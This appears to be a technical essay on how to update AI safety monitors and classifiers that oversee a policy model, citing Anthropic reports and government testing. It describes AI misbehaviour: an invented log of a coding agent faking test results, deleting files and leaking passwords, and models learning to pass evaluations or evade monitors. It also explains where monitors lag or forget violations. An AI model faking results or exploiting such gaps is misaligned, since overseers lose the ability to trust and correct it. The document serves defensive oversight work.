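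### Who leads, how fast and how far

If a policy will train hard against the monitor, developers should train the monitor first, on as wide a range of violations as they can, and then freeze it for the policy's whole run. This approach is proved for idealised prover–verifier games and tested at small scale. Developers should usually keep updating a monitor that screens live traffic, because users and new models change the traffic whatever the monitor does (inferred). If that monitor can't check for every violation, its checks should be chosen at random, which is proved to be best in the two-violation game.

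A monitor that tracks a changing policy can be too slow or too noisy, since its squared tracking error is of order α + β²/α². To see which problem is larger, operators can randomly split the latest labels into two halves and fit a monitor to each. Disagreement between these two monitors measures the noise. If the deployed monitor disagrees with both by much more than that, it is lagging and needs more frequent updates. If all three disagree about equally, more labels or smaller steps would help more. The trade-off is proved under the assumptions of tracking theory, but this way of measuring it is an inference.

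Partial updates prevent the overshooting that full refits cause when the policy reacts strongly (proved for linear loops). A cautious operator might begin by moving a tenth of the way toward the full refit. For a neural monitor, the simplest method is to average the scores of the old version and the full refit, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and train the next version to reproduce the average (inferred). Developers should still close serious gaps as soon as they are found, and make only changes in general strictness gradual (inferred).

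Developers should keep examples of every known kind of violation, balance the training data by kind instead of by date, and reserve some examples of each kind for testing. Long memory has been proved to stabilise linear loops and has been tested in simulations with small neural monitors. The advice to balance by kind is an inference.

Continuous release is somewhat more stable than scheduled release with the same average lag, but in Omelchenko's model, several small releases per unit of lag remove most of the difference. Scheduled versions also stay unchanged long enough to test. Operators can get much of the benefit of both by freezing and testing each version, then moving traffic to it gradually, perhaps 10% a day. A tested version then checks every output, while the average strictness changes almost continuously (inferred).

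### Labels are the slowest part of the loop

Human labels add a third timescale to those of the policy and the monitor. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) put the time to build a new classifier at 30 to 40 minutes and the time to evaluate it at one to two hours. Human review is much slower. Anthropic's April 2026 alignment risk update described monitors that read what its internal AI agents do, a second stage that filters the monitors' flags, and researchers who then review about 50 transcripts a week.

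Fifty labels a week allow only slow corrections. If they came from a random sample in which 10% were violations, the estimated rate would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Pooling eight weeks of labels would reduce the margin to about 3 points, but it would also hide any swing that repeats every eight weeks. Anthropic's reviewers see the transcripts that look most concerning. This is a good way to find violations, but it doesn't measure how common they are, so operators also need a random sample (inferred).

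A labelling backlog can destabilise a loop even if nobody changes a learning rate. Suppose 60 flagged outputs arrive each week and people can label only 50. The waiting time then grows by 1.4 days every week. If the monitor corrects 5% of a deviation per day, swings begin to grow once the delay exceeds about 31 days, which happens after 22 weeks.

A more sensitive monitor can start such a backlog. When Anthropic switched one of its internal monitors to a version that reasons before giving a verdict, the share of internal traffic it flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%. A second stage discards 95% of the flags, so the extra ones don't necessarily reach people, but that stage then largely determines which flags people see.

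Anthropic had this kind of backlog in its training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on. By spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge each one that its tools flagged. Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review. Pausing the fast process until the slow one catches up is a sensible response to a label backlog, and usually better than retraining a monitor on old labels (inferred).

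Anthropic also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms. If a monitor learns from such verdicts, the point where it settles shifts, and changing how fast the monitor learns relative to the policy can't correct that.

Automatic judges supply labels almost immediately but make systematic errors. A small random sample of human labels can correct the judge's estimate of the overall violation rate. If a judge finds violations in 8% of 10,000 outputs, and people checking a random 200 of them find a rate 2 percentage points higher than the judge found on the same 200, the corrected estimate is 10%. This estimate is unbiased if the human labels are correct, but it is noisy with only 200 checks.

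### Four measurements

Operators can measure how far the deployed monitor has fallen behind by fitting a new monitor to current data and finding the share of recent outputs that the two classify differently. A small share doesn't show that either monitor is right, because repeated updates to the monitor and policy can settle into a state where both monitors make the same errors, and both may lack data on violations that have become rare.

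Swings in the violation rate help identify the cause of instability. If the rate alternates between high and low from one release to the next, the refits are probably overshooting. If the swings have a period of about four times the delay in labelling and deployment, the delay is more likely the cause. The ratio between the sizes of successive swings shows whether the loop is settling. Operators should track each kind of violation separately.

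Developers should test every new version of the monitor on the same archive of old violations to see whether it has forgotten how to detect any. They must keep these test cases out of the training data. Cross-play extends the test to outputs from all earlier policies.

A held-out monitor, which nobody uses for training, can reveal errors that the deployed monitor and policy have come to share. It should start from a different pretrained model, or it may have the same blind spots as the deployed monitor. People should label a sample of the cases that the held-out monitor flags and the deployed one passes, because these are the most useful. If developers start choosing releases by their agreement with the held-out monitor, they need a new one, because choosing this way is a mild form of training. The recommendation to use all four measurements together is an inference, although GAN research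 and Zhou and Tao's experiment support judging progress by something that neither learner optimises.

### A log of six versions

The following figures are invented. The policy is a coding agent, and each month its operators move the monitor 40% of the way towards a full refit on that month's data. People label a random sample of 5,000 outputs a month for three kinds of violation. The violation rates and the gap are per 1,000 outputs.

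| Version | File deletions | Faked test results | Password leaks | Archived leaks caught | Gap to a fresh monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 96% | 39 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 95% | 29 |
| 3 | 27 | 30 | 0 | 88% | 24 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 0 | 74% | 20 |
| 5 | 23 | 30 | 1 | 55% | 18 |
| 6 | 18 | 10 | 9 | 38% | 22 |

File deletions show a damped oscillation around a rate of about 20. Each swing is about 60% as large as the previous one and in the opposite direction, so each version multiplies the deviation by −0.6. In the linear model of partial refits, that factor equals 1 − s(1 + ρ). With s = 0.4, 1 + ρ is 4, and the best fraction is s = 0.25. Changing s is not urgent, because the swings are dying out. The last one, from 23 to 18, is already hard to distinguish from sampling noise, since each figure has a standard error of about 2.

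Faked test results show a persistent cycle, with a factor of −1. Here 1 + ρ is 5 and the best fraction is 0.2. The policy reacts more strongly to the monitor on faked test results than on file deletions, so a step that is merely too large for file deletions makes faked test results swing indefinitely. Using a fraction of 0.2 for the whole monitor would end this cycle in about one version and shrink the deviation in file deletions to a fifth with each version.

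If the cycle continued after that change, the operators should check whether the agent was alternating between two ways of faking results. They could run version 6 on the outputs from each earlier month and count the cases of each. If the agent was alternating, keeping examples of both in the training data would matter more than taking smaller steps. If the monitor can't learn both, the operators could choose checks at random instead.

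Password leaks are an example of forgetting by the monitor. The agent stopped leaking passwords before version 1 of the monitor, so recent data contained no examples, and each version recognised fewer of the archived leaks. The leaks returned with version 5 and were nine times as frequent with version 6. The operators should put old examples back into the training data, which does not require any change in speed. They should also block any release that catches clearly fewer archived violations than the last audited version did.

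The gap to a fresh monitor would have given no warning of this. From version 1 to version 5, the share of archived leaks that the monitor caught fell from 96% to 55%, yet the gap shrank because the fresh monitor, fitted only to recent data, also had almost no examples of leaks. The gap widened only with version 6, when leaks had become more frequent.

### How long an evaluation stays valid

An evaluation of a monitored system covers one policy paired with one monitor. A new policy may produce violations that the monitor can't recognise, and a new monitor may miss violations that the old version caught. An operator who serves three policies and releases six monitor versions runs 18 pairs, and testing one pair provides little evidence about the rest.

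The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the problem for policies that learn from their users. Test results for a frozen model stay valid until its next release, but they soon go out of date if the model keeps learning. The essay suggests setting limits on drift that trigger a new evaluation, logging what each update changed, separating stable safety components from those that learn, and certifying the model continuously. According to the essay, none of these methods is fully developed, and a model could learn to pass evaluations if they become part of what it trains on.

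Drift limits and update logs would suit monitors too (inferred). A drift limit should compare each version with the last audited one, because small losses add up. If the limit instead allows each release to catch one percentage point fewer violations than the release before it, the monitor can lose 12 points over twelve monthly releases and still pass every check.

Frozen, audited releases let investigators reproduce a verdict and let operators return to an earlier version. They also prevent the policy from steering the monitor's parameters between releases. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a related benefit for policies, called the last-mover advantage. Developers now apply safety measures after other training has finished, so later learning can't undo them. Continual learning removes this advantage, and the post notes that auditing checkpoints at regular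 intervals would take a lot of resources.

The case for continual updates is that a frozen monitor becomes outdated. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report measured the benefit of updating using about 16,000 red-teaming prompts, which came from people trying to get past the classifier. The company split the prompts by date, had language models write variations on the earlier half, trained a classifier on these variations and tested it on the later half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. But false alarms rose on some datasets, including from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of difficult biology questions.

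A split by date is a better test than a random one, because a deployed monitor always runs on newer data than it was trained on. But the people who wrote the later prompts had not encountered the updated classifier, so the result doesn't show how they would have adapted to it.

The same problem affects comparisons between versions. In Anthropic's April 2026 tests, the reasoning monitor caught 93% of 69 successful hidden tasks in one benchmark, up from 70% for its predecessor. But an outside tester had developed most of the attacks in another part of the evaluation by working against the predecessor, so those results may overstate the new version's performance. A few scores fell. For example, the new monitor flagged five of seven internal transcripts chosen for reckless behaviour or security risk, while the old one flagged six. With only seven transcripts, the difference may be due to chance,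 but it is a reason to report each test separately instead of an average.

For most deployed monitors, frequent small releases and occasional full audits are a reasonable compromise (inferred). Each release would have to pass automatic tests on current traffic and the archive before going live, and would stay frozen while live. Full audits would take place at a fixed interval, or earlier if the monitor reached its drift limit or the operators introduced a substantially different policy.

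### What Anthropic discloses about its updates

Anthropic's public pages describe several classifier updates but no fixed schedule. According to its *Transparency Hub*, the company "regularly" updates its detection methods, including classifiers, and publishes risk reports every three to six months. In explaining the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says the classifiers might change in response to feedback and experience.

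According to the 2025 safeguards report, adjusting a classifier to fix a vulnerability can often take 1 to 10 days, and new kinds of defence take weeks to months. Anthropic committed to reassessing the overall case for its safeguards at least once a year, and to investigating within 30 days if it learns of a change that could materially weaken the case. A classifier could therefore go through many versions between two full assessments. The report's largest red-teaming results came from earlier classifiers. The deployed ones were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms, so Anthropic could not guarantee they were equally robust.

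Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a retrained cybersecurity classifier on June 30, 18 days after the US government restricted the model because of a reported bypass. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless coding requests more often, but the announcement does not give the size of the increase. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards, which is the right comparison for an update.

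For the biology update in August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, 85% fewer biology requests went to the fallback model. Anthropic also checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful content, but published no figure. Although the cybersecurity update made a classifier stricter and the biology update made one more lenient, these were different classifiers, so the updates are not evidence of oscillation.

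US CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute each evaluated several iterations of Anthropic's classifiers before deployment, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a later generation went through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and refused 0.05% of production traffic.

Human testing on that scale is hard to repeat for every update. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares an automated red-teaming system with bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws, on three generations of production classifiers. The bounties ran from April 20 to September 11, 2026. If all three generations were live in those 144 days, each lasted about seven weeks on average, so a bounty that takes months may end after developers have replaced its target. The automated system matched or beat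 the best human submission in all 24 combinations of question and classifier, and it took 24 to 48 hours, so developers could use it to re-test every release.

Internal monitors appear to get less re-testing. In April 2026, Anthropic said that it regularly updated its second-stage filters "without evaluating its effect on recall", meaning the share of real violations that the filters pass on to people. Monitors can also change when the models they run on are replaced. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's later report, notes that one internal monitor had moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 while another stayed on Opus 4.6. The commentary also mentions an eleven-month classifier gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier.

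Operators can detect such failures by planting known violations in the traffic after every update and counting how many reach a reviewer (inferred). Anthropic did this once, with five transcripts, and its second stage surfaced four. Five is too few to be reassuring, because even if all five had come through, the true share could have been as low as 55% at the 95% confidence level. To show a share of at least 95% with the same confidence, an operator would have to plant 59 violations and have all of them reach a reviewer.
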